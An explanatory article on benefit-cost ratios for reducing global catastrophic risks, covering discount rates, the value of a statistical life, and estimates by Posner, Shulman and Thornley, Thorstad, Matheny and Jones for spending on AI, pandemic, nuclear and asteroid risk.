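# Benefit-cost ratios for the global governance of AI and other catastrophic risks, and how they compare with military spending

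## What is a benefit-cost ratio, and how does it apply to a disaster that has not happened?

Benefit-cost analysis is a way of judging a project by comparing its likely gains with its costs, both expressed in money. Governments use it for roads, dams and pollution rules. Since the early 2000s, a small number of economists, lawyers and philosophers have also applied it to global catastrophes, meaning events that would kill a large share of humanity, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster involving artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these events also carry an existential risk, which is a chance of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. These researchers want to know whether a treaty, an inspection agency or a programme of safety research would repay its cost, and how the return compares with that on other government spending, especially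 military spending.

The usual summary figure is the benefit-cost ratio: the present value of a project's expected benefits divided by the present value of its costs. Above 1, the project pays. In symbols:

ratio = Σ E(Bₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ ÷ Σ Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

E(Bₜ) is the expected benefit in year t, Cₜ is the cost in that year, and Σ is the sum over all years. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which analysts reduce future benefits and costs to compare them with present ones.

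### A flood barrier

A hypothetical town on a river has a 2% chance each year of a flood that would do $1 billion of damage. A barrier would cut that chance to 1%. It would cost $100 million, paid up front, and last 30 years.

The barrier doesn't save the town $1 billion, because the flood may never come. What the town buys is a lower chance of a loss, and the value of that is the cut in probability times the size of the loss: 1 percentage point of $1 billion, or $10 million a year. Economists call this the expected benefit. It is an average over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability. (A percentage point is an absolute change. The fall from 2% to 1% is one percentage point and also a 50% relative cut, so a writer who mixes up the two here will be wrong by a factor of fifty.)

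Over 30 years the expected benefits add up to $300 million, three times the cost, but much of that arrives late. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the benefits are worth $184 million today, and the ratio is 1.8. At 7% they are worth $124 million, and the ratio is 1.2.

Thirty years without a flood wouldn't show that the town was wrong to spend $100 million on the barrier, although the money would look wasted in hindsight. The chance of no flood in that time is about 55% even with no barrier. Real cities face similar odds. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008), by the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, cites a US Army Corps of Engineers estimate for New Orleans, which flooded in 2005. The estimated chance of a flood there was 0.33% a year, or almost 10% over 30 years.

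### Probabilities without a record

The town can get its 2% from river records, but nobody has a record of AI disasters, and nobody could keep one of human extinctions. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), a simulation study from Taiwan, reports that most studies in the field rely on heavy assumptions, simulations or expert opinion because they have no historical frequencies.

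Asteroids are the exception. Astronomers can track the objects that come near the Earth and study past impacts on the Earth and Moon. From these they estimate that a rock 10 kilometres across, enough to kill most or all people, hits the Earth once every 50 to 100 million years (Parson 2007, *The Big One*).

For other dangers, analysts have to build a probability from several estimates, and one way is to start from near-misses. Suppose, to invent some numbers again, that a false alarm serious enough to put a nuclear launch decision before a head of state happens once in ten years, and that one such alarm in a hundred would end in a launch. The chance of a launch is then 1 in 1,000 a year. The frequency of false alarms can come from archives, but the share that would end in a launch is somebody's judgement, and a tenfold error in it makes the final probability wrong by the same factor.

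Analysts can sometimes use theory to set an upper limit on the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Before a new particle collider started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, physicists considered whether it could produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched until nothing was left of the Earth. They reasoned from the fact that the Moon still exists after cosmic rays have bombarded it for billions of years. A team at CERN, the European laboratory, concluded that the chance was at most 1 in 500 million a year. The Brookhaven team's limit was 1 in 500,000, and other assumptions gave limits from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion. Most experts think the true chance is far lower than any of these limits, perhaps zero, so an analyst who uses one of them as a best guess in the formula will overstate the danger.

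Where neither near-misses nor theory gives much purchase, as with AI, analysts mostly ask experts for a number.

### Pricing deaths and delay

A flood also kills people, and economists use the value of a statistical life to count those deaths in the same sum as damaged houses. This value is what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure for analyses with 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million in 2012. The evidence comes from choices in which people trade money against safety, such as which job to take or which product to buy.

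If the flood in the invented town also killed 100 people, and each life were valued at a round $10 million, the loss would double to $2 billion and the ratio at 3.5% would rise from 1.8 to 3.7. For a disaster that kills billions, the value of the lives lost far outweighs everything else in the calculation.

Regulators do not always put a money value on the deaths their rules prevent. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped doing so for its rules on fine particles and ozone because it considered its past valuations too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026).

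The discount rate can affect the ratio as much as the value placed on a life. *Discounting* (HM Treasury, 2026) divides the British government's standard rate of 3.5% into three parts: 0.5% for impatience, 1.0% for catastrophic risk, and 2.0% because people are expected to grow 2.0% richer each year, so an extra pound will mean less to them. The Treasury applies a lower rate, 1.5%, to lives and health, because a year of life doesn't lose its value as incomes rise. Applying that rate to the 100 deaths would make the town's ratio 4.2.

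American officials use a 7% discount rate for public investments. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set that rate in *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) because it is roughly what an average private investment earns before tax. OMB replaced the circular in 2023, then brought the old text back in April 2025 with a memo, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025).

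The gap between the two countries is noticeable over 30 years and much larger over a century. A billion dollars of damage avoided 100 years from now is worth about $51 million today on the British schedule, whose discount rate falls to 3.0% after year 30 and to 2.5% after year 75. At a constant 7%, it is worth about $1.2 million.

The British rate is also an odd choice here. Its 1.0% for catastrophic risk is an allowance for shocks from outside the project, such as natural disasters, and it makes the future count for less. That seems reasonable for a road, but for a project meant to make a catastrophe less likely, the analyst would be treating as fixed the risk that the project is supposed to change. OMB's short-lived *Circular No. A-94* (2023) made a related point about pandemics, that preparation may do the most good when people are worst off, which would justify a lower discount rate than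 usual.

### A high ratio and a large gain

Suppose the town can choose the barrier's height. The first three metres cost $60 million and bring $160 million of benefits in present value. The fourth metre costs another $40 million and brings $24 million. The whole barrier has an average ratio of 1.8, as before, but the marginal ratio, the benefit per additional dollar, is only 0.6 for the fourth metre. The town does better to stop at three metres, which leaves it $100 million ahead instead of $84 million. Anyone deciding whether to expand a budget needs the marginal ratio, which is usually much harder to estimate than the average.

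A project with a high ratio can also have a small effect. A $1 million project that yields $50 million has a ratio of 50 and a net gain of $49 million. A $10 billion project that yields $30 billion has a ratio of only 3, but its net gain is $20 billion, about 400 times as much. This is why OMB uses net present value, benefits minus costs, as its standard test and treats other measures as supplements. The ratio is useful when money is limited and projects can grow or shrink, because an official with a fixed budget gets the most from it by funding the highest marginal ratios first. British officials seem to have relied too heavily on ratios, since HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists "continued over-emphasis" on them among the problems to fix.

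### Whose benefits count

The choice of whose benefits to count affects the ratio more than most technical choices do. Under the restored 1992 rules, American analysts focus on benefits to US citizens and report effects abroad separately. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so for a catastrophe that strikes all regions alike, an analyst following these rules counts about one in twenty-five of the deaths avoided.

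Suppose a treaty costs $10 billion and reduces a worldwide risk by an amount worth $100 billion. The benefit-cost ratio for the world as a whole is 10. For a country that receives 4% of the benefit and pays the entire bill, the ratio is 0.4, so it should refuse if it counts only its own benefits. A bloc that receives a quarter of the benefit would have a ratio of 2.5 and should pay for the treaty alone if necessary, though it would prefer that others paid. Economists call this kind of risk reduction a global public good because it benefits every country, including those that don't pay, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others. Treaties and international agencies are attempts to overcome that temptation, which is much of the reason the economics of catastrophe is also a question of governance.

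The law professor Michael Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that adding up the statistical lives of everyone alive at the time of an extinction misses part of the harm, because extinction also prevents all future lives. How to count those lives is an ethical question, and the estimated benefits vary widely with the answer. The baseline calculation in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* gives every generation equal weight, with a discount rate of zero and a horizon on the scale of a million years. In such a calculation, nearly all the benefit goes to people who will live long after today's voters and taxpayers.

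### From flood control to extinction

American benefit-cost analysis largely developed around flood works. In the Flood Control Act of 1936, Congress required that the benefits of federal projects exceed their costs. Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* was the first sustained use of the method on extinction-level risks, and it covers asteroids, the strangelet scenario, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism.

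Posner's main method was to work backwards from spending to probability. He divided what the world spends each year on avoiding a disaster by the loss if it happens, which gives the yearly probability at which the spending would just break even. If scientists think the real probability is much higher, the world is probably spending too little. In 2004 it spent about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat. Posner put the loss from an impact that kills everyone at $600 trillion, counting 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future lives, at $50,000 each. The break-even probability is then roughly 1 in 150 million a year, not far from scientists' estimates. For a smaller asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people, at $2 million each, the loss is $3 quadrillion and the break-even probability is about 1 in 750 million. The estimated chance of such a strike is 1 in 250,000, about 3,000 times higher.

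Posner valued a life at $50,000, a hundredth of the usual figure, for any danger with a probability below one in a million. Parson finds none of the reasons for this remotely persuasive. With the usual value, the larger asteroid would justify a good deal more spending too.

Even a very small probability of catastrophe can reverse the result, as the collider shows. Without the strangelet risk, Posner's figures give it a net gain of $400 million. Posner then added a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of losing $600 trillion. Over ten years, at a 3% discount rate, that risk has a present cost of about $500 million, which turns the gain into a net loss of $100 million. With the CERN ceiling of 1 in 500 million, the risk costs $10 million and the collider has a net gain of about $390 million.

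Parson's more general complaint is that Posner compared total spending with total expected loss, which doesn't show what another dollar would achieve. Suppose the probability of disaster P falls as spending E rises, according to P = k × E⁻ᵃ, so that 1% more spending lowers the probability by about a%. If L is the loss from the disaster, society does best by minimising spending plus expected loss, E + P × L, which happens when E/L = a × P. Posner's rule, E/L = P, holds only if a is 1. If a is 0.1, the right budget is a tenth of the expected loss that remains. If spending can't lower the risk, the right budget is zero, however large the loss. Parson accepts the rule as a rough guide, since Posner used it only to compare numbers that are far apart, and agrees that all four risks deserved more attention than they were getting.

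More formal estimates followed. In 2007, Jason Matheny calculated that halving the risk of an extinction-level asteroid strike this century would be worth far more than it cost, and researchers have since published estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Governments have been slower to adopt the method. In the United States, Livermore explains, the White House reviews the costs and benefits of a regulation only after an agency has proposed one. If agencies do nothing about a catastrophic risk, there is no proposal to review, and nobody has to estimate the cost of inaction.

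## What is a small cut in the risk of catastrophe worth in money?

No American agency has had to estimate what a small cut in the risk of catastrophe is worth, but Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley did so for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025). They asked whether the federal government should spend up to $400 billion over ten years to make nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters less likely. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They count only American lives, at the dollar values American agencies already use, and leave out future generations so that a government could accept their case without adopting any unusual ethical view.

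### The sum for the United States

They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one is 17%. At a constant rate, that is 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion kills at least 5/9 of them, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

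They then suppose that $400 billion of prevention lowers the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is multiplication:

- 0.1 points × 5/9 is a cut of about 0.055 points in each American's risk of death.
- 0.055 points × 330 million people is 181,500 expected deaths avoided.
- 181,500 × $7 million is $1.27 trillion.
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰, for ten years at a 7% discount rate, is $646 billion.

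Dividing by $400 billion gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.6.

The 17% makes the 0.1-point cut believable, though it doesn't appear in any of those four lines. If the decade's risk is 1.85%, the package has to remove about a twentieth of it, but if the risk were 0.2%, the package would have to remove half, which is much harder to believe.

Most of the other choices lower the ratio. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's 2021 range, whose central value was $11.8 million. Shulman and Thornley put the whole cost at the start of the decade and the whole benefit at the end, and they round the cost up from $319.6 billion. Without the rounding, the ratio is 2.0. They also calculate the ratio counting only benefits to Americans alive now, who would get about 80% of the years of life saved. Those years are worth $517 billion, and the ratio is still 1.3.

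| Cut in the decade's risk | Value of a statistical life | Discount rate | Benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.1 points, Americans alive today only | $7 million | 7% | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| 0.1 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $1.6 trillion | 4.0 |
| 0.5 points | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

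Shulman and Thornley consider the version in the last row more reasonable. Its ratio is about 12 times the ratio in the first row. The larger cut in risk accounts for a factor of 5, and the higher value of life and lower discount rate together account for about 2.5. So the estimate depends mostly on how much the spending would reduce the risk, and a cut of 0.5 percentage points would remove more than a quarter of the decade's risk.

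Health economists often price a year of life instead of a whole life. At $100,000 for a year in good health, the 0.1-point cut is worth $412 billion, and the package barely breaks even. At $50,000, a figure American analysts have used since the 1990s, the benefit-cost ratio is about 0.5. Shulman and Thornley think $50,000 is out of date, but that many of the individual measures would be worth their cost even at that value.

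### How well supported is the 0.1?

Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point figure with a thought experiment. They imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025, which differ in whatever we are unsure about, in proportion to the evidence. If a party has a 55% chance of winning the next election on that evidence, it wins in 55% of the worlds. They claim that in at least one world in a thousand, the package would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade.

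Describing the 0.1-point cut as one world in a thousand makes it easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that a full defence of the figure would need more room than they had, and that experts disagree about the effects of several of the nuclear measures.

They support the 17% better, by comparing Ord's estimates with other published ones, although forecasters differ widely. Two of Ord's numbers are for existential catastrophes, but his 5% for nuclear war is for the war itself, so it belongs in the total only if a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people. That depends on how badly smoke from burning cities would damage harvests, and Shulman expects a milder effect than the chapter's estimates. The constant rate per decade is also a simplification, since the worst years for AI and engineered pathogens may come later. They also assume that everyone on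 Earth is equally likely to die, which seems doubtful for a nuclear war in which the United States is a target.

On the cautious inputs, the package's benefits would cover its cost if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points. With the central value of life and a 3% discount rate, a cut of 0.025 points, or 1 in 4,000, would be enough.

The case for pandemic spending can be checked against past events. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a chance of about 1% a year. Lowering that to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, and the pandemic measures in the package cost about $30 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley think a one-fifth cut is easily achievable, which is also a judgement, but about a kind of event that has happened before.

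### Where the $400 billion goes

Nearly all of the money is for biology. The largest item is $176.4 billion for ten years of the pandemic preparations in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, such as better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic. A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would look for new pathogens in rivers and sewage, would cost $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run, or $122.4 billion over the decade. A larger budget for the body that oversees the Biological Weapons Convention adds $0.8 billion. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for nuclear measures, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and strengthening international inspections, and up to $10 billion for AI.

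The $10 billion for AI would fund research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, research on how the systems work internally, and work on rules and institutions. This is about 3% of the total, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates. Shulman and Thornley don't separately estimate what the AI spending would achieve. On their cautious inputs, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade. Ord's 10% risk from AI per century is about 1% per decade, so the spending would break even if it reduced that risk by about 1/700.

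The ratio of 1.6 is an average over the package, and the marginal ratio could be lower. If half of the money produced three-quarters of the cut in risk, that half would have a ratio of 2.4 and the other half a ratio of 0.8, so a government should fund only the more effective half.

One reason to expect something like this, according to Shulman and Thornley, is that safety measures partly replace one another. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability and the observatory would halve the second. Either one alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point for the same price.

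### Smaller countries

The ratio is much lower for a smaller country that pays the whole cost alone. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and its government values a statistical life at about £2 million, roughly a fifth of the American figure of $11.8 million. The same cut in a worldwide risk is therefore worth about a twenty-fifth as much to Britain. If Britain paid the $400 billion alone, the most favourable American ratio, 20, would become 0.8. Even at the 1.5% discount rate that the British Treasury uses for lives and health, it would be 0.93. The cautious ratio of 1.6 would fall to about 0.1.

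Shulman and Thornley answer that countries can share the cost. In their example, a measure costs $1 trillion, cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points and brings Americans $646 billion in benefits, so the United States shouldn't fund it alone. If other countries paid half, the American benefit-cost ratio would be 1.3. Similarly, if Britain put $16 billion into a joint $400 billion programme, its ratio on the favourable inputs would again be 20.

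Other countries have good reason to contribute. A 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people means 5 million fewer expected deaths, of which only 181,500 are American. But the United States comes out ahead even if it pays for everything, so Britain does best by contributing nothing and letting the United States pay.

### Circular A-4 and the discount rate

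The 7% rate in the cautious version comes from Circular A-4, OMB's guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. In the 2003 version, OMB told agencies to run their analyses at both 3% and 7%. Circular A-94, which covers public investments, has its own 7% rate.

In November 2023 OMB replaced the earlier Circular A-4 and dropped its 7% discount rate, the National Law Review reported. The new default rate was 2.0%. OMB (2023) started from the average return on ten-year US government bonds over thirty years, which was 1.7% after inflation, and added 0.3 points because it switched to a different measure of inflation. The April draft had proposed 1.7% (Xie, *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*).

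The discount rate fell in steps for more distant years, reaching 1.1% for 2164 to 2172, because future interest rates are uncertain. If the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, a dollar in 100 years is worth either 37 cents or 5 cents today. The average, 21 cents, matches a constant rate of about 1.6%, below the midpoint of 2%. Over longer periods, the low rates affect the average more. OMB averaged this way over 100,000 simulated paths of interest rates.

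The new rules applied to proposed regulations from March 2024 and to the remaining final ones from 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), that directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and restore the 2003 text. Agencies must again use discount rates of both 3% and 7%, according to OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*.

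The change matters moderately for a benefit ten years away and far more for one a century away. The cautious American ratio is 1.6 at a discount rate of 7%, 2.4 at 3% and 2.6 at 2%. A billion dollars of damage avoided in 2125 was worth about $153 million in 2025 under the 2023 schedule. Under the restored guidance it is worth $52 million at 3%, and almost nothing at 7%.

### People not yet born

Many people who worry about extinction care most about the generations that would never exist. Shulman and Thornley call them longtermists and think their view is a poor guide for a government. If the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else, a tiny cut in risk justifies almost any sacrifice now. Governments might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or cut pensions and health care to pay for prevention, and voters wouldn't tolerate this for long. Shulman and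 Thornley would rather governments count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. At $5 per American per year, that is $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough to build refuges where survivors could restart civilisation.

The sum can also be done with future people counted fully. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant R, humanity lasts 1/R years on average, so a risk of 0.1% a year means 1,000 years. We can then model a cut that halves the risk for one century, after which it returns to R.

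Over 100 years the chance of extinction is about 100R, if R is small. Halving the risk makes it about 50R, so an extra 50R of probability goes to reaching the end of the century. Humanity can then expect another 1/R years. The gain is

50R × 1/R = 50 years,

whatever R is. A higher risk means that halving it removes more danger, but it also means that the future which this protects is shorter, and the two effects cancel.

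The cancellation isn't perfect when R is large. The exact gain is (1 − q)/R, where q is the chance of surviving the century at the halved risk.

| Yearly risk | Average survival | Chance of surviving the century | Same, with the risk halved | Years gained | Years gained, discounted at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 61% | 39 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 95% | 49 | 1.0 |
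| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99.0% | 99.5% | 50 | 0.1 |

The last column shows how much the gain depends on leaving future years undiscounted. Discounting them at 2% a year removes most of the gain, and what remains is roughly proportional to the yearly risk. Without discounting, the gain is almost the same whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.01%.

The simulation study from Taiwan, *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, uses the undiscounted version. The researchers converted several published guesses about extinction into yearly risks. For example, the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of an even chance of disaster by the end of the century becomes about 0.8% a year. They treat about 0.07% to 1.5% a year as plausible. Halving the risk from 2026 to 2125 adds 35.24 to 49.08 years of expected survival, very close to what the formula gives. For a steady population of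 8.4 billion, that is 296 to 412 billion years of life.

The researchers were surprised that the result hardly changed when they shortened humanity's maximum lifespan from 1.6 million years to 10,000. Under their formula, humanity lasts between about 70 and 1,400 years on average at the risks they consider plausible, so it almost never reaches even the shorter limit.

The value in money is less clear, because the study gives two ranges for the same gain, $1,315 to $1,831 trillion in one passage and $3,582 to $4,988 trillion shortly afterwards. The researchers say they multiplied the years gained by the value of everything the world produces in a year. That implies world output of about $37 trillion for the lower range and about $102 trillion for the higher one, but the study quotes a forecast of $113.8 trillion for 2025. Multiplying the years of life saved by the study's figure for output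 per person, $13,138, gives about $3,900 to $5,400 trillion, which is closer to the higher range but doesn't match it either. Until the researchers correct this, the life-years are the safer figures to use.

They also tried discounting, and found that any rate above 0.0001% a year made some of the benefits negative. Less risk can't leave humanity worse off in a model like this, so the negative values must come from how they cut off the calculation at 1.6 million years. The last column of the table has no cut-off, so it avoids this problem.

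### A limit on very large claims

The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) uses the same cancellation to argue against the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, fighting poverty. In its model, each century of human life is worth v and carries the same risk of extinction, r, so surviving the present century opens up a future worth v/r. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it is worth f × v. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one extra century. Removing a trillionth of it is worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting a few people out of poverty might do more good.

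The result is awkward for anyone who thinks the danger is very high, because a high risk in every century means a short future, which leaves less to gain from surviving this century. A project that cuts this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points adds half a year of expected survival if the risk is 20% in every century, and 50 years if it is 0.2%.

If all of Shulman and Thornley's 17% risk were extinction risk, their 0.1-point cut would add about 0.6 years for 8.4 billion people, or 5 billion years of life. Treating it all as extinction risk overstates the danger. If only people alive today count, and each has about 44 years left, as Americans do on average, the cut saves about 370 million years of life. Counting everyone who might ever live therefore makes the benefit around thirteen times larger, before any discounting, but still far below the trillions of lives in some arguments about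 the far future.

Thorstad also tested two assumptions that might support the larger claims. The first is that future centuries will be worth more than this one, because more people will live in them and live better. If the value grows steadily with each century, removing 10% of this century's risk is worth half of the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times the present century when it is 0.2%. The second is that an action could lower the risk in every future century. When the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in all of them is worth only five-ninths of the present century.

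Thorstad thinks the most promising escape is what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils. On this view the risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, survivors can expect about 1,000 more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points then adds an expected century, 200 times as much as when the risk stays at 20%. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports such a fall. Thorstad's later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), identifies three errors in the calculations behind the largest claims.

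A reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, points out that nobody knows the long-run risk well enough to assume it is high. Someone who thinks annual risks of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely should expect humanity to last 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 10,000, and most of that comes from the lower risk. This averaging, which also lowers the long-term discount rate, makes a fixed cut in risk, such as 0.1 percentage points, more valuable. But it doesn't change the value of a proportional cut, because halving the risk for a century adds about 50 years at either level of risk.

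### Asteroids

Jason Matheny's 2007 estimate for asteroid defence looks far more favourable than any of these, largely because it assumes a very long future. The Lifeboat Foundation, which had Matheny on an advisory board, gives his figure as about $2.50 per year of life saved for defending the Earth against an extinction-size asteroid.

The number is easy to reconstruct. The chance of such an impact is about 1 in 100 million a year, or 1 in a million over a century. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* notes that Matheny assumed the defence would be 50% effective, which lowers the century's risk by 1 in 2 million. Matheny also assumed that, if nothing preventable killed humanity this century, people would last as long as an earlier human species, *Homo erectus*, which leaves about 1.6 million years. One 2-millionth of that is 0.8 years, or 8 billion years of life for 10 billion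 people. At $2.50 per year of life, the programme would cost about $20 billion.

If AI, engineered pathogens and war together carry a constant 0.1% annual risk of extinction, humanity's expected future shrinks from 1.6 million years to 1,000, and the asteroid defence costs about $4,000 per year of life instead of $2.50. That is still far below the $100,000 a health economist might accept, but these other risks cut the benefit of the defence by more than 99.9%.

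Matheny's second argument doesn't depend on the distant future. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes his claim that ordinary values of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity had only a generation left. Extinction-size asteroids are too rare to justify that much, since a 1-in-100-million annual chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 expected deaths a year, worth about $560 million at $7 million each. Smaller, more frequent impacts could justify it. Posner's example of an asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people, with an annual chance of 1 in 250,000, means 6,000 expected deaths a year, which falls in Matheny's range at a few million dollars each. By comparison, AI Impacts cites a 2010 estimate that finding 90% of the asteroids wider than 140 metres and testing a way to deflect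 one would cost $250 million a year for somewhat under a decade.

Shulman and Thornley object to how Matheny used the $2.50 figure. It counts every future generation, while the thresholds that make it look cheap come from ordinary health policy, which values a year of a living patient's life. They think that if governments funded everything that passed this mixed test, spending on preventing catastrophes would rise beyond what most citizens would accept.

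## How much of national income is it worth spending on AI risk?

Shulman and Thornley assessed whether a fixed budget would be worth its cost, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimated how large the budget should be. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones concluded that under most assumptions the United States should spend at least 1% of its gross domestic product (GDP) every year on making AI less dangerous. Like Shulman and Thornley, he leaves future generations out of the main calculation.

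### A choice between consumption and safety

The model has one typical person with an income y, who divides it between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. A period lasts several years, ten in the main case. At the end of it a single danger either kills everyone or goes away for good. If it goes away, the person lives out a remaining life worth V. The person therefore maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

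Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, and β marks down the future. It makes sense to keep spending until the last dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the resulting cut in risk is worth. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last factor, v, is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, so v is about 180. This formula is close to Parson's corrected version of Posner's rule, in which the right budget is the elasticity times the expected loss.

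For a first estimate, Jones supposes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its level, and that the risk is 1%:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

### The full model

A constant elasticity can't hold over a wide range of spending, so Jones replaces it with a curve. Some of the risk stays whatever anybody spends. The rest shrinks by a constant proportion with each further year's worth of GDP. In the baseline case:

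- The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything.
- Money can remove half of that.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, or 0.25 percentage points.
- The danger arrives in ten years.

By then someone who is 40 today will have 30 years left to live instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million. Discounting at 1% a year lowers it a little further.

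The best choice in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the risk starts at 0.5%, or to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%. Jones also ran the model with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, and the best share averaged 8.1%.

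More effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget. If spending a year's GDP removed four-fifths of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend would fall to 12.5%, because a smaller budget would remove most of that risk. If it removed only a fifth, the best share would fall to 7.2%, because the money would achieve less.

### The first dollar's benefit-cost ratio

Jones also shows that the best budget can be zero, depending on the benefit-cost ratio of the first dollar. That ratio is the rate at which the first spending reduces risk, multiplied by the value of removing the risk.

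Ageing and discounting reduce the 180 years of consumption to roughly 120, so removing the whole 1% risk is worth 1.2 years of consumption, or 1.2 years of GDP, since the model treats the two as equal. Only half the risk is removable, so the maximum benefit of spending is 0.6 years of GDP. Jones approximates the speed at which spending reduces the risk as 0.5 × 10 years, or 5, which gives a benefit-cost ratio of 5 × 0.6 = 3. The exact speed is −10 × ln(0.5), or 6.9, because the risk falls fastest at the start. With the exact speed and the unrounded benefit of 0.61 years, the ratio is 4.2.

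If this ratio is below 1, the right budget is zero. On Jones's curve, each dollar removes less risk than the one before and is harder to give up, because the person has less left to live on, so no later dollar can do better than the first. That conclusion depends on the shape of the curve. An inspection agency too small to inspect anything would return nothing on its first million dollars but might return a great deal on its hundredth million.

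### Ten years of costs

The model's units don't match. By Jones's figures, removing the entire 1% risk is worth 1.2 years of GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to 1.58 years of GDP and removes only a third of the risk. Each person gives up about $88,000 over the decade to reduce the chance of losing a life worth $7.5 million by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth about $25,000.

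The mismatch arises because the model includes ten years of the spending's effect (the 10 in 0.5 × 10) but compares the benefit with one year's income. If ten years of benefit are compared with ten years of cost, every first-dollar ratio falls to a tenth of its value.

| Case | Jones's best share of GDP | First-dollar ratio in Jones's units | Ratio with ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 4.2 | 0.42 |
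| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9% | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5% | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| One future generation counted | 29.5% | 15.5 | 1.6 |

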